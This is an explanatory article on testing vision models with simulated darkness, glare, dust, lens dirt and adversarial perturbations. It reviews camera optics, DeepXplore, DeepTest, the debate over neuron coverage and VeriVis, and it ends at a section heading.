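# Testing vision models with changed lighting and blocked views: dust, glare, darkness and dirty lenses

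## What light, dirt and obstruction do to a camera image

A vision model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns information about it, such as the name of the main object, the outlines of pedestrians, or how far to turn a steering wheel. Developers mostly measure its accuracy on photographs that resemble its training data. Models in cars and robots also have to work when the sun shines into the lens, mud dries on the cover, a truck ahead raises dust, or one of several cameras fails. Testers therefore alter clear images to imitate these conditions and check whether the model's output changes.

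Any deliberate change of this kind is called a perturbation. If it follows a preset recipe and takes no account of the model under test, it is usually called a corruption, and most recipes come in a few fixed strengths called severity levels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists glare, condensation on the lens, raindrops and fog among the environmental faults of car cameras, and provides 41 routines for simulating camera faults of all kinds at four severity levels. Whether such a routine tests conditions a car will meet depends on how closely the altered image matches what a camera would have recorded, which is first a question of optics and electronics.

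### From light to pixel values

A lens throws light onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. During the exposure each cell turns arriving photons into electrons, and the camera converts the charge into a number. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, write the conversion as

y = g·x + b + ε

x is the number of electrons, g is the gain (how many digital units the camera assigns to each electron), b is the black level (the output in total darkness) and ε is read noise, the small random error of the circuitry. The maximum output is 16,383 for a 14-bit sensor. A cell that reaches the maximum is saturated, so more light doesn't change its output, and any texture in a saturated region can't be recovered.

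A second kind of noise is already present in x. Photons arrive at random, so a cell that collects N electrons on average will vary by about √N. This shot noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 electrons, 10% at 100 electrons and 50% at 4 electrons. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out that even a perfect sensor would have it. Raising the gain does not help much, since it multiplies both the signal and the shot noise.

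Up to this point the numbers are proportional to light, apart from the black level and the noise. The camera's processor then fills in colours, corrects their balance and applies a tone curve. People notice smaller relative differences in shadows than in highlights, so the curve spends more of the 256 available levels on dark tones. A common approximation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

stored value = light^(1/2.2)

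Most vision models receive these stored values, and most simple perturbations alter them directly.

Conditions outside the sensor act earlier, on the light. One equation covers nearly all of them:

observed light = transmission × scene light + stray light

Transmission is the fraction of the scene's light that gets through, from 0 to 1, and it can differ from pixel to pixel. Stray light is light that reaches a pixel from outside the part of the scene that pixel should show. An opaque object pressed against the lens has a transmission of 0 and adds almost no stray light, so the pixels behind it are black and no processing can recover the scene there. A dirty lens has a transmission between 0 and 1 and adds some stray light. Glare leaves transmission near 1 and adds a lot of stray light. Darkness has the same effect as low transmission across the whole image with no stray light, so turning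 the lamps down to a fifth of their brightness gives the same picture as a grey filter that passes a fifth of the light.

### Darkness and glare

Dimming a scene's lighting reduces the light from every surface by the same factor, so the stored values of bright pixels fall by more than those of dark pixels. Subtracting the same amount from every pixel, the easiest way to darken a stored image, does not reproduce this. For example, suppose a pale wall is stored at 0.8 and a dark coat at 0.2. Undoing the tone curve gives light values of about 0.61 and 0.029, so the wall sends the camera 21 times as much light as the coat. Halving the light leaves that ratio at 21 but lowers the stored values to 0.58 and 0.15.

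Subtracting 0.1 from each stored value lowers the wall from 0.8 to 0.7 and the coat from 0.2 to 0.1. This is equivalent to removing a quarter of the light from the wall and 78% from the coat. Everything that began below 0.1 turns black. No change of lamp has this effect. Adding 0.1 is just as unrealistic, because it gives the coat 2.4 times its original light and the wall only 1.3 times.

Multiplying the stored values is better. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a robustness test of driving models, scales image intensity by 0.4 and 1.6 to imitate tunnel entries and direct sun. Under a pure 2.2 curve, scaling stored values by 0.4 is the same as cutting the light to about 13%, and it preserves the proportions between objects. But scaling down a bright photograph leaves its shadows clean, whereas a photograph taken in low light is grainy with noise.

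*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tests how much sensor noise matters in simulated darkness. It darkens images by undoing the tone curve, multiplying the light by 2^−ΔEV (each unit of ΔEV halves it) and encoding the result again. Its five levels run from a quarter of the light down to 1/512, and a parallel set of images adds simulated sensor noise. To check which method was more realistic, *DarkQA* used indoor scenes photographed in both normal and low light, darkened the normal photograph by each method and compared it with the real dark one. The divergence between simulated and real noise patterns was 14.8 with dimming alone and 3.3 with the noise model. Ordinary pixel similarity barely differed (25.4 against 26.1 decibels), so a tester who checked only that figure could easily conclude that the noise was unimportant. The vision-language models tested, which take images and text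 and answer in text, lost more accuracy on the noisy images than on those that were only dimmed.

Pais and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Dotphoton, ran a similar test on a detector that finds people. Its accuracy on real photographs appeared not to vary with light level, but fewer than 100 of the people in the test set had an average below 100 electrons per pixel, so this result was weak evidence about real darkness. The researchers then took 500 well-lit people and reduced the number of electrons in each image step by step, with noise to match. Average precision, a combined score for finding people and placing the boxes correctly, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and the detector found nobody below 3.5.

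That last result assumes the gain stays fixed. Real cameras usually respond to darkness with a longer exposure or a higher gain, so the picture is fairly bright and very grainy. A test that only darkens images therefore imitates a camera with locked settings. When Pais and colleagues matched the gain as well and compared simulated dark images with real ones, their noise-aware method came closer to the real scores than plain scaling did. The simulated and real scores still differed at the strictest requirement for box placement. This could mean that the detector reacts differently to simulated images, or only that human labels are less precise on dark photographs.

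Glare adds light to the image. An ideal lens would focus a bright point onto one pixel, but in a real camera a little of the light scatters off the glass, the barrel and the sensor and spreads over the whole image. Talvala, Adams and colleagues call the resulting loss of contrast veiling glare in *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging*, and its source can be outside the picture. In their example, the glare at a pixel is 15 times as strong as the true signal, which leaves the signal only 16 of an 8-bit sensor's 256 levels, or 4 bits. With that much glare, a surface twice as bright as its neighbour would differ from it in the image by a ratio of only 17 to 16. If the signal and glare together exceed the sensor's maximum for both surfaces, both turn the same white.

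Adding a constant to every pixel is a fair imitation of glare only if it is done before the tone curve. Extra light of 0.1 then raises the stored value of the dark coat from 0.2 to 0.39, but that of the pale wall only from 0.8 to 0.86. Adding a constant to the stored values would raise both by the same amount, which imitates neither glare nor a change in illumination.

### Dirt near the lens, dust in the air

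For lens soiling (dust, mud, water or other matter on the lens or its cover) the standard account is that of Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*. Their equation is the one above with a blur in it:

I = I₀ · (α ∗ k) + I_α ∗ k

I₀ is the clean scene, α is the fraction of light that the dirt lets through, and I_α is the light that the dirt scatters towards the sensor. "∗ k" stands for blurring, which occurs because the lens focuses on the scene and not on its own surface.

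A small speck of dirt in front of the lens slightly dims a wide area of the image. Light from a distant point reaches the camera as a bundle of nearly parallel rays as wide as the aperture, and the lens focuses the whole bundle onto one pixel. If the aperture is 3 mm wide and a speck of mud is 0.5 mm wide, the speck can block at most 1/36 of any bundle, so no pixel loses more than about 3% of its light. The loss is spread over a disc called the circle of confusion. *NeRFocus* (2022) derives the disc's diameter from the thin-lens equation; for a camera focused far away, it is aperture × focal length ÷ distance to the dirt. With the same 3 mm aperture, a focal length of 6 mm and dirt 10 mm in front of the lens, the diameter is 1.8 mm, nearly a third of the width of a 6 mm sensor.

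A speck on the lens gives a faint, soft smudge. It cannot produce the small black rectangles that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, put on test images to represent lens dirt. Once dirt is wider than the aperture, it can block all the light from some points in the scene, and a black core appears inside the smudge. Li and Cao (2025), in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, photographed scenes through clean and dirty panes 3 to 12 cm from the lens. Every dirty image had blurred, partly blocked regions, and those with thick matter such as muddy water or clods also had completely blocked regions. A black patch is therefore a tolerable stand-in for the middle of a mud splash, but its edges are too sharp, and many vision models are most sensitive to edges.

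Two further properties follow from Gu and colleagues' equation. Wherever the blurred transmission stays above zero, the fine detail of the scene remains at reduced strength, so in principle a model can still use it. The scattered light depends on the total light that falls on the lens, not on the part of the scene behind the dirt. The same dirty lens can therefore look nearly clean in shade and milky under a low sun, a change that a fixed dirt overlay doesn't reproduce. Gu and colleagues checked the claim by projecting shifted checkerboards onto a scene and separating the two terms, and the prediction was off by 0.6% on average.

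Dust in the air needs one more ingredient, which is distance. Each metre of dusty air removes the same fraction of the light that is left, so

transmission = exp(−βd)

where d is the distance to the object and β measures how thick the dust is. The lost light gives way to light that the particles scatter into the view:

observed light = scene light × exp(−βd) + A × (1 − exp(−βd))

A is the colour and brightness of the dusty air. With β at 0.03 per metre, 55% of an object's light reaches the camera from 20 m away and 5% from 100 m. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses this value for moderate fog because meteorologists put the limit of visibility at the distance where contrast has dropped to 5%, here 100 m.

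Dust reduces contrast more at greater distances, which a uniform brightness shift can't imitate. For example, if a pedestrian differs from the wall behind by 0.4 on the light scale, dust cuts the difference to 0.22 at 20 m and to 0.02 at 100 m. A brightness shift changes the pedestrian and the wall by the same amount at any distance, so the stored difference between them stays the same unless pixel values clip. To simulate dust, a tester needs the distance for every pixel, either from a simulator or from an estimate.

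The formula comes from work on fog and fits dust less well. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) assumes air of even density and a constant atmospheric light, which generally holds only by day. The dust plume behind a truck is uneven. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Analysis for Sand Dust Image Reconstruction* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that sand grains have a radius of about 25 micrometres, against 1 to 10 for fog droplets, and that the usual haze equation, strictly speaking, does not hold for them. It keeps the exponential but changes the colour term, since dusty air is brightest in red and weakest in blue. Its β runs from 0.3 to 0.6, on estimated depths with no stated unit, so it cannot be compared with the 0.03 per metre above.

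Real dust is easy to film on a dirt road. For *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025), researchers drove a pickup truck back and forth in front of their cameras to raise dust. The quality of the model's segmentation (its division of the image into road, vegetation and so on) fell as dusty frames replaced clear ones in the test set. Such footage has no matching image of the same scene at the same moment without the dust.

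### Pixel-level attacks and their budgets

Much of the research on fragile vision models concerns perturbations that no weather produces. A pixel-level attack computes a separate change for each pixel so as to cause an error while staying too small to notice. If x is the image, δ the change and L a measure of how wrong the model's output is, the attacker looks for

the δ that maximises L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

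The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the whole change. Two common norms are the largest change to any single value and the Euclidean size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Attackers with access to the model's internals find δ by following the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the error.

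Keeping the change too small to see ensures that the right answer stays the same, so an altered output must be a mistake. Pei and colleagues describe this limit as the method's main restriction, since a person would have to check each image if the changes were larger. Light and dirt make it harder to establish a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is wrong. For example, a stop sign may be unrecognizable to anyone in a photograph at 1/512 of its original light.

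A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. When each value is scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits are 4/255 or 8/255 for the largest change to any one value and 3 for the Euclidean size of the whole change. The table compares these limits with ordinary changes.

| Change | Largest change to one value | Euclidean size | Pixels affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, budget 4/255 | 4/255 | at most 6.1 | up to all |
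| Attack, budget 8/255 | 8/255 | at most 12.2 | up to all |
| Attack, Euclidean budget 3 | about 2/255 if spread evenly | 3 | up to all |
| Brightness shift of 0.1 | 25.5/255 | 38.8 | all |
| Half the light, on an even mid-grey image | about 34/255 | 52 | all |
| Black 30×30 patch on mid-grey | 127.5/255 | 26 | 1.8% |

A modest brightness shift is three to six times as large as the single-value budgets allow and thirteen times as large as the Euclidean one allows. Yet most classifiers still recognise a photograph that is 0.1 brighter, while a computed change of 4/255 can ruin the accuracy of an ordinary model. The damage depends at least as much on the direction of the change as on its size, and an attacker can choose that direction using 150,528 numbers. A model's resistance to every change within a budget does not guarantee resistance to a change well outside it.

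The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the current model at each step and trains it on the attacked images. The aim is a low error under the worst δ that the budget allows. Corruption tests instead apply preset changes to many images and average the errors, so a model can score well and still fail badly at one setting. Worst-case testing can also be used for changes such as weather, not just for computed noise. A tester can search for the worst brightness or the worst position of a patch, and with only one or two numbers to vary, the search can be close to exhaustive.

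### Failures that pixel-level attacks miss

Advocates of testing with light and dirt often claim that it reveals failures that pixel-level attacks miss. This claim can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Given the sizes above, it would not be surprising if a model that resists pixel-level attacks still failed under changed light. To test this, one can take an adversarially trained model, confirm that it resists attacks within its perturbation budget, and then dim, brighten or cover its images. The more interesting question is whether adversarial training helps a little with changed light, has no effect, or makes performance worse.

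Darkening images and attacking them may expose different errors in the same model. To find out, one has to run both tests and compare which images fail and what wrong answers the model gives. A long list of failures under darkness is not enough, because an attack might have made the model fail on all the same images.

The most ambitious claim is that tests with light and dirt predict failures in use better than attacks do. Altered images alone can't establish this. It requires records of models working behind real lenses, ideally several models, to check whether the ones that score poorly on the test also fail on the road. The physics of the camera matters most for this claim. A sharp black square or a constant added to every pixel may reveal real errors, different from those an attack finds, but a real lens may never produce the images that trigger them.

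## DeepXplore: searching for brightness changes and patches that make models disagree

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore in 2017 to test vision models on changes too large for a pixel-level attack, such as a darker road or a dirty lens, without having a person check every image. The program starts with a photograph on which several models agree and alters it step by step until one model gives a different answer from the others.

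### Disagreement in place of a right answer

Programmers call this differential testing. For example, they might compile one program with several C compilers and compare the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler probably has a bug. Pei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to driving models. If one model steers left and two others steer right on the same image, at least one model is probably wrong, and testers can find this out without labeling the image.

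This test oracle can miss real errors and report false ones. If all the models make the same mistake, they agree and the test passes. Pei and colleagues think this rarely happens, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But their own three driving networks were not very independent, because all were variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 design and were trained on the same photographs, which the online school Udacity had released for a self-driving competition. The oracle can report a false error when models disagree about an image that has no right answer, such as an almost black frame, or when they give different steering angles that are both safe.

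The models must also differ enough for the search to find inputs on which they disagree. When Pei and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on sets that differed by only one of 60,000 images, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. It needed 257 steps on average when the sets differed by 10,000 images.

### The objective and the search

DeepXplore follows the gradient, as pixel-level attacks do, but towards a different goal. Let F_k(x)[c] be the probability that model k assigns to answer c for image x, where c is the answer that every model gave for the unaltered seed image. DeepXplore picks one model, j, at random and changes x so as to increase

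obj(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

The sum runs over all the models except j, so it rewards images on which the others stay confident in the original answer. The term with λ₁ penalises model j's confidence in that answer. In the last term, f_n(x) is the output of neuron n, one of the small computing units that make up a network. DeepXplore chooses a neuron that no test image has activated so far. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms, and Pei and colleagues set them to 1 and 0.1 for images.

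Suppose three classifiers are each 90% sure that a photograph shows a car. Without the neuron term, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If darkening the photograph lowers model j's confidence to 0.3 and the other two models' confidence to only 0.8, the objective rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, and the search keeps darkening the photograph.

At each step, DeepXplore computes the gradient, which measures how the objective would change if each pixel changed slightly. It adjusts the gradient to allow only a permitted kind of change, multiplies it by a step size and adds it to the image. If the models now disagree, DeepXplore saves the image, records which neurons it activated and moves to the next seed. Otherwise it takes another step. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but changes the model while holding the images fixed. DeepXplore needs access to the internals of every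 model it tests.

The formula requires models that output probabilities, but a steering network outputs a single angle. Pei and colleagues don't say how far apart two angles must be to count as a disagreement. The driving results depend on this threshold, because if it were small enough, almost any two angles would count as a disagreement.

The neuron term serves a measure that Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore:

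neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test image activates ÷ all neurons

A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold t. The paper's formula requires every test image to activate the neuron, but in the experiments one image is enough. Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is of almost no use for testing a neural network, since nearly any input runs all the code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random photographs ran 100% of the code of each steering network but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.75. They hoped that images that activate new neurons would reveal new kinds of error rather than repeat the same one.

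### A brightness shift, a rectangle and dark patches

What DeepXplore can find depends on which changes the search may make. Pei and colleagues defined three constraints for images.

The lighting constraint makes DeepXplore change every pixel by the same amount. DeepXplore averages the gradient over the whole image and uses the sign of the average to decide whether the next step makes the image brighter or darker. Because the search varies only overall brightness, a simple loop over brightness levels would produce much the same images. A later tool, VeriVis, checks every level this way. Real changes in lighting also don't shift all stored pixel values equally.

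Another constraint confines the change to a single rectangle, which DeepXplore may place anywhere in the image. Pei and colleagues present this as a camera lens blocked accidentally or deliberately. The search adds the gradient inside the rectangle unchanged, rather than filling it with black or the colour of a leaf or a strip of tape. Each pixel there therefore changes separately in whatever direction increases the objective, limited only by the range of pixel values. The result looks less like a blocked lens than an adversarial patch, a small area of computed pixels that someone could print and stick on an object. A model that fails on such a rectangle might have no trouble with a plain black one of the same size.

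To simulate dirt on the lens, DeepXplore picks several tiny squares and only allows them to darken. If the average gradient in a square is positive, which would brighten it, that gradient is set to zero. Repeated steps produce small, scattered dark patches. These are closer to real obstruction than the computed rectangle because the search mainly controls where the patches go, not the pattern inside them.

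### What the disagreements show

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 randomly chosen seed images for each of nine vision networks. For the three steering networks, it found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that caused disagreement, equal to 86% to 97% of the number of seeds. For three well-known classifiers of everyday photographs, the counts were between 1,969 and 1,996. The counts varied more for networks that recognize handwritten digits, from 827 to 1,968.

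All of these counts come from the lighting constraint. DeepXplore shows the rectangle and the dark patches only in example pictures and doesn't report how often either one makes models disagree.

The best-known example is a pair of photographs of a bend in a road. A steering network correctly chose a left turn for the original, but for a slightly darker copy it chose a right turn, towards the guard rail. A mild brightness change, with no computed pattern in it, can therefore reverse a steering decision. The test used a single frame and no moving car, so it doesn't show that a car would have crashed. A real system would receive another image a fraction of a second later and might correct itself.

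The totals are weaker evidence than this one pair. The lighting constraint, as Pei and colleagues describe it, limits the total shift only by the range of pixel values. Some of the 1,720 to 1,930 images may be only a little darker than the original, while others may be too dark or washed out for any answer to be reliable. Nobody checked them all, and the paper doesn't break the counts down by the size of the shift.

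Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore with a pixel-level attack on other questions, including neuron coverage. Given equal numbers of images, DeepXplore's images covered 33.2% more neurons on average than the attack's and 34.4% more than random test photographs. This is unsurprising, because DeepXplore searches for images that activate new neurons and the attack does not. The result would matter a great deal if neuron coverage predicted errors, but critics later disputed that it does.

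In another experiment, Pei and colleagues took three networks trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, added 100 images from each method to the training set, and trained the networks a little longer. DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than the attack's images or random ones did. The networks labeled DeepXplore's images automatically by majority vote.

Pei and colleagues did not compare the failures image by image, so we can't tell from either comparison whether the darker and brighter images exposed errors that the attack missed. None of these networks had defences against attacks, so a pixel-level attack would probably have made them fail on most of the same seeds too.

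### DeepTest and the steering angle that should not change

Many developers have only one model to test, so they cannot look for disagreements between models. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with DeepXplore, instead uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's output should change when its input changes in a known way. For example, a tester can expect the steering angle for a bend to stay about the same when it starts to rain, even without knowing the perfect angle.

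The strictest version of the rule would require the same angle before and after the change. A driver can safely vary the angle a little, however, so this would flag many harmless differences. Tian and colleagues settled on

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE

θ̂ is the angle that the human driver steered, θ_t is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The tester chooses λ, which sets how many times larger than usual the squared error may be. The rule compares the network with the driver and not with its own earlier answer. It therefore needs a recorded human angle for every seed image, which DeepXplore doesn't.

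The tolerance is generous. Tian and colleagues scale steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, and report an MSE of 0.06 for one network, Chauffeur. With λ at 5, the setting for their main results, the squared error must exceed five times that MSE, or 0.3. Taken at face value, this means Chauffeur's steering angle must differ from the human driver's by almost 14 degrees before DeepTest reports an error.

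Tian and colleagues used DeepTest to test three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition. They changed the brightness and contrast of images, blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them, and added fog and rain. DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. The researchers looked through the images and judged 130 of the errors, about 2%, to be false alarms. The number of errors varied widely between conditions.

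| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Blur and geometric changes | 24 | 85 | 34 | 143 |

Almost two-thirds of the errors (4,112) came from one network, Rambo, under one kind of fog. Tian and colleagues made the fog and rain by combining Photoshop filters, and they don't mention using the distances to objects, which realistic fog requires. Rambo's errors may therefore reflect sensitivity to this filter as much as a weakness in fog. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that real weather may not reproduce their images exactly.

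The counts also depend heavily on λ. For the simple changes, which exclude rain, fog and guided combinations, DeepTest reported 23,391 errors with λ at 1, 330 at 5 and 3 at 10. Fog errors fell much less over the same range, from 9,018 to 2,801. This suggests that fog caused large errors while most errors under the simple changes were modest, a difference that the phrase "thousands of erroneous behaviors" does not show.

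For their brightness change, Tian and colleagues added between 10 and 100 to pixel values that run up to 255, so they tested brighter roads but not darker ones. Their contrast change multiplies each pixel value by 1.2 to 3. Under the usual tone curve, this is equivalent to multiplying the light by about 1.5 to 11, until pixels saturate, so it imitates stronger light better than their brightness change does.

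DeepTest also leaves out some settings altogether. A large rotation changes the correct steering angle, so a metamorphic rule would raise false alarms there. To avoid these, DeepTest counts errors under a simple change only if the network's average error at that setting stays close to its average on the original images. This filter works for rotation but suits brightness changes poorly. If a certain brightness made a network steer wrongly on most images, the average error would jump and DeepTest would count none of the errors at that setting. The 144 brightness errors are therefore scattered failures at settings the network otherwise handled well.

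Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on two-thirds of its foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on the rainy ones, and it did no worse on the original images. The same filters produced the training and test images, so Epoch may have improved on filtered images without improving in real weather.

### Does neuron coverage find more errors?

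Tian and colleagues also used neuron coverage to guide their search. DeepTest tries pairs of changes, keeps an altered image if it activates new neurons, and then alters that image again. For the image-reading part of Chauffeur, this raised coverage from the 46% reached with 100 seed photographs to 88%. As evidence that coverage is worth raising, they reported that it correlates with the steering angle. The correlation was strong for Epoch (0.78) but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. With that many images even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, and the last two are too weak to be much evidence that raising coverage is worthwhile.

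The coverage measure soon drew criticism. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage. Pei and colleagues had found high coverage much harder to reach, with 10,000 digit images covering only 58% to 84% of the neurons in their three digit networks. They had also noticed that the result depends greatly on the activation threshold, so a tester can make the same set of images look thorough or superficial by changing it.

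*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised a more basic problem with programs such as DeepXplore. They search for errors and for coverage at the same time, so the errors they find may be due to the search for errors rather than the search for coverage. The paper's preliminary experiments suggested that this was more likely.

The largest test came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* To two standard pixel-level attacks, they added a term that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly over a network's neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, including two of the steering networks from DeepXplore. Coverage was a poor guide to how many attacks in a set succeeded. Only 2 of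 the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

This is strong evidence against using coverage as a target for attacks. It is weaker evidence about changed lighting, because Harel-Canada and colleagues counted only successful pixel-level attacks as defects. They didn't test whether higher coverage helps to find failures in darkness or behind a dirty lens. They also say that their result is a lack of correlation and that coverage is not useless, but they warn against treating it as the objective.

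DeepXplore's evidence that coverage helps is weak. In three runs on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues compared tests generated with and without the neuron-coverage term. With the term, the altered images differed more from their seeds (in one run, the pixel changes summed to 283 rather than 238), which they interpreted as greater diversity. But these runs used the lighting constraint, which changes every pixel by the same amount, so a larger sum means a larger brightness shift, not more varied tests. The number of disagreements between models also fell with the term in all three runs, from 871 to 776 in the run cited above.

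Researchers have since proposed many replacements, which are still debated. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examine a 2023 measure called NLC, which tracks how widely neuron outputs spread and how they vary together. They point out that adding tests can lower NLC. If two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. The inventors of NLC had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order changed the score by up to 10.4%.

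Plain neuron coverage doesn't have this defect, because a neuron stays on the list once it has been activated. This keeps the records tidy, but it doesn't resolve the objection of Harel-Canada and colleagues, who doubted that a higher score leads to more errors found.

### Images that no longer have the right answer

Both DeepXplore and DeepTest assume that an altered image still has the same correct answer as the original. Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested this assumption in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* by showing 220 people images from five generators, including DeepXplore. An image counted as valid if people could recognise it as belonging to the task, for example as some handwritten digit. Riccio and Tonella also checked whether valid images still showed the same thing as their seed images.

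| DeepXplore's images | Valid | Valid images that kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81% | 92% |
| House numbers | 77% | 79% |
| Everyday photographs | 90% | 94% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that roughly 75% of the reported failures are genuine errors for handwritten digits, 61% for house numbers and 85% for photographs. Even at the highest of these rates, hundreds of the cases in DeepXplore's original totals would not be genuine errors.

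The rates don't transfer directly, though. Riccio and Tonella changed DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network, whereas the original looks for disagreement among several. They used no driving images, and the photographs were 20 altered pictures of pizza. They also describe the patches differently from Pei and colleagues. For house numbers, the two people who judged each image agreed on only 68% of the images, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the rest, which were presumably the hardest to read.

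They also tested two programs that filter out invalid images automatically. Each program learns what the training images look like and rejects anything too different. On handwritten digits, both accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's images, while people accepted 81%. The training digits are white on pure black, and DeepXplore often turns the background grey, but people can still read the digit. Such filters are a poor choice for testing changed lighting because they tend to reject images for that very change.

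Riccio and Tonella argue that tools that alter pixels directly are more useful for security than for ordinary testing, because a camera would rarely record such images unless it malfunctioned. This seems right for the computed rectangle. The argument is less convincing for a uniform brightness shift, which is a crude version of something cameras do record.

### Image editors in place of filters

Researchers tried early on to replace fog made in Photoshop with better images. *DeepRoad* (2018) trained a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce images resembling a given collection, to add rain or snow to ordinary road photographs. It kept DeepTest's metamorphic approach but dropped neuron coverage.

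*AutoMT* (2025) uses general-purpose image editors that follow written instructions, so testers no longer have to train a separate model for each kind of weather. A language model first selects a suitable metamorphic relation from a database. If the relation requires a new object, FLUX.1-Fill paints it into a marked region and matches the light and shadows around it. If the whole scene has to change, InstructPix2Pix edits the image using an instruction such as "make it rainy". A video model trained on driving footage then generates the following frames, because editing each frame separately could make the rain or the new object flicker.

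When a car has several cameras, edits to their images must match across all the views. *SceneCrafter* (2025) edits the views together and uses driving-specific signals instead of text to control the edits more precisely. Much other work on generative testing does not edit photographs. For example, the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers models that generate road layouts and the paths of other vehicles.

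These editors make more kinds of test possible and make them look more convincing, but they lack the measurable scale and consistency of the crude methods. With a brightness shift, a tester can try every value and report where the model begins to fail. "Make it rainy" has no such scale, and it may produce drizzle in one picture and a downpour in another.

Simple pixel changes also make the right answer easier to know. Adding 20 to every pixel cannot move a lane marking or remove a parked car. An editor that redraws the scene can do both, and the correct steering angle may then change. Older generative models had this problem in the study by Riccio and Tonella. People accepted 90% of the house numbers from one such generator, Sinvad, as valid images, but only 9% of these still showed the original digit. DeepXplore's cruder images kept it in 79% of cases. Today's editors are far better and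 may not fail as often, but a metamorphic test that relies on them needs a separate check that the edited image still shows the same road.

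## VeriVis: checking every brightness level and patch position

DeepXplore's gradient search can miss a brightness shift that makes a model fail. In December 2017, the four researchers who created DeepXplore proposed a way to rule this out. Their paper, *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), describes VeriVis, a program that generates every distinct image a given change can produce from a photograph and runs the model on all of them. If the model gives the same answer for all of them, that change cannot make it fail on that photograph.

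### Why the cases can be counted

A brightness shift has one parameter, the amount added to every pixel. Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a shift of 10.3 produces the same image as a whole-number shift. A shift of 255 turns every pixel white and a shift of −255 turns every pixel black, so there are only 511 shifts to check, whatever the size of the image.

A patch of fixed size and colour has two parameters, the row and column of its upper-left corner. On a 224×224 image, a 20×20 patch can start in any of 205 columns and 205 rows, which makes 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions.

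Nobody could check every image that a pixel-level attack might produce this way. If the attack can change each of the image's 150,528 values by up to 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, and the number of possible images has about 185,000 digits.

Other changes take more work because their parameters are continuous. For contrast, VeriVis multiplies every pixel value by a gain. If the program rounds down, a pixel of value 100 becomes 101 at a gain of 1.01, and a pixel of value 50 becomes 51 at 1.02. Between one such gain and the next, the image stays the same. Pei and colleagues call the points where the image changes critical parameter values. For contrast, each is a ratio of two pixel values, so there are at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 of them. Pei and colleagues tested gains from 0.5 to 2, which under the usual tone curve correspond to 22% to 460% of the original light. For rotation,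 VeriVis computes the angles at which some pixel's path crosses the midpoint between two grid positions. A 224×224 image turned by up to 2 degrees either way has at most 95,496 critical angles.

The method becomes slow when changes are combined, because the numbers of possible changes multiply. Combining every brightness shift with every position of the 20×20 patch produces 21.5 million images. The classifier VGG-19 took 5.9 milliseconds per image on the researchers' laptop, so checking every combination for one photograph would take about 35 hours.

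### What counts as a violation

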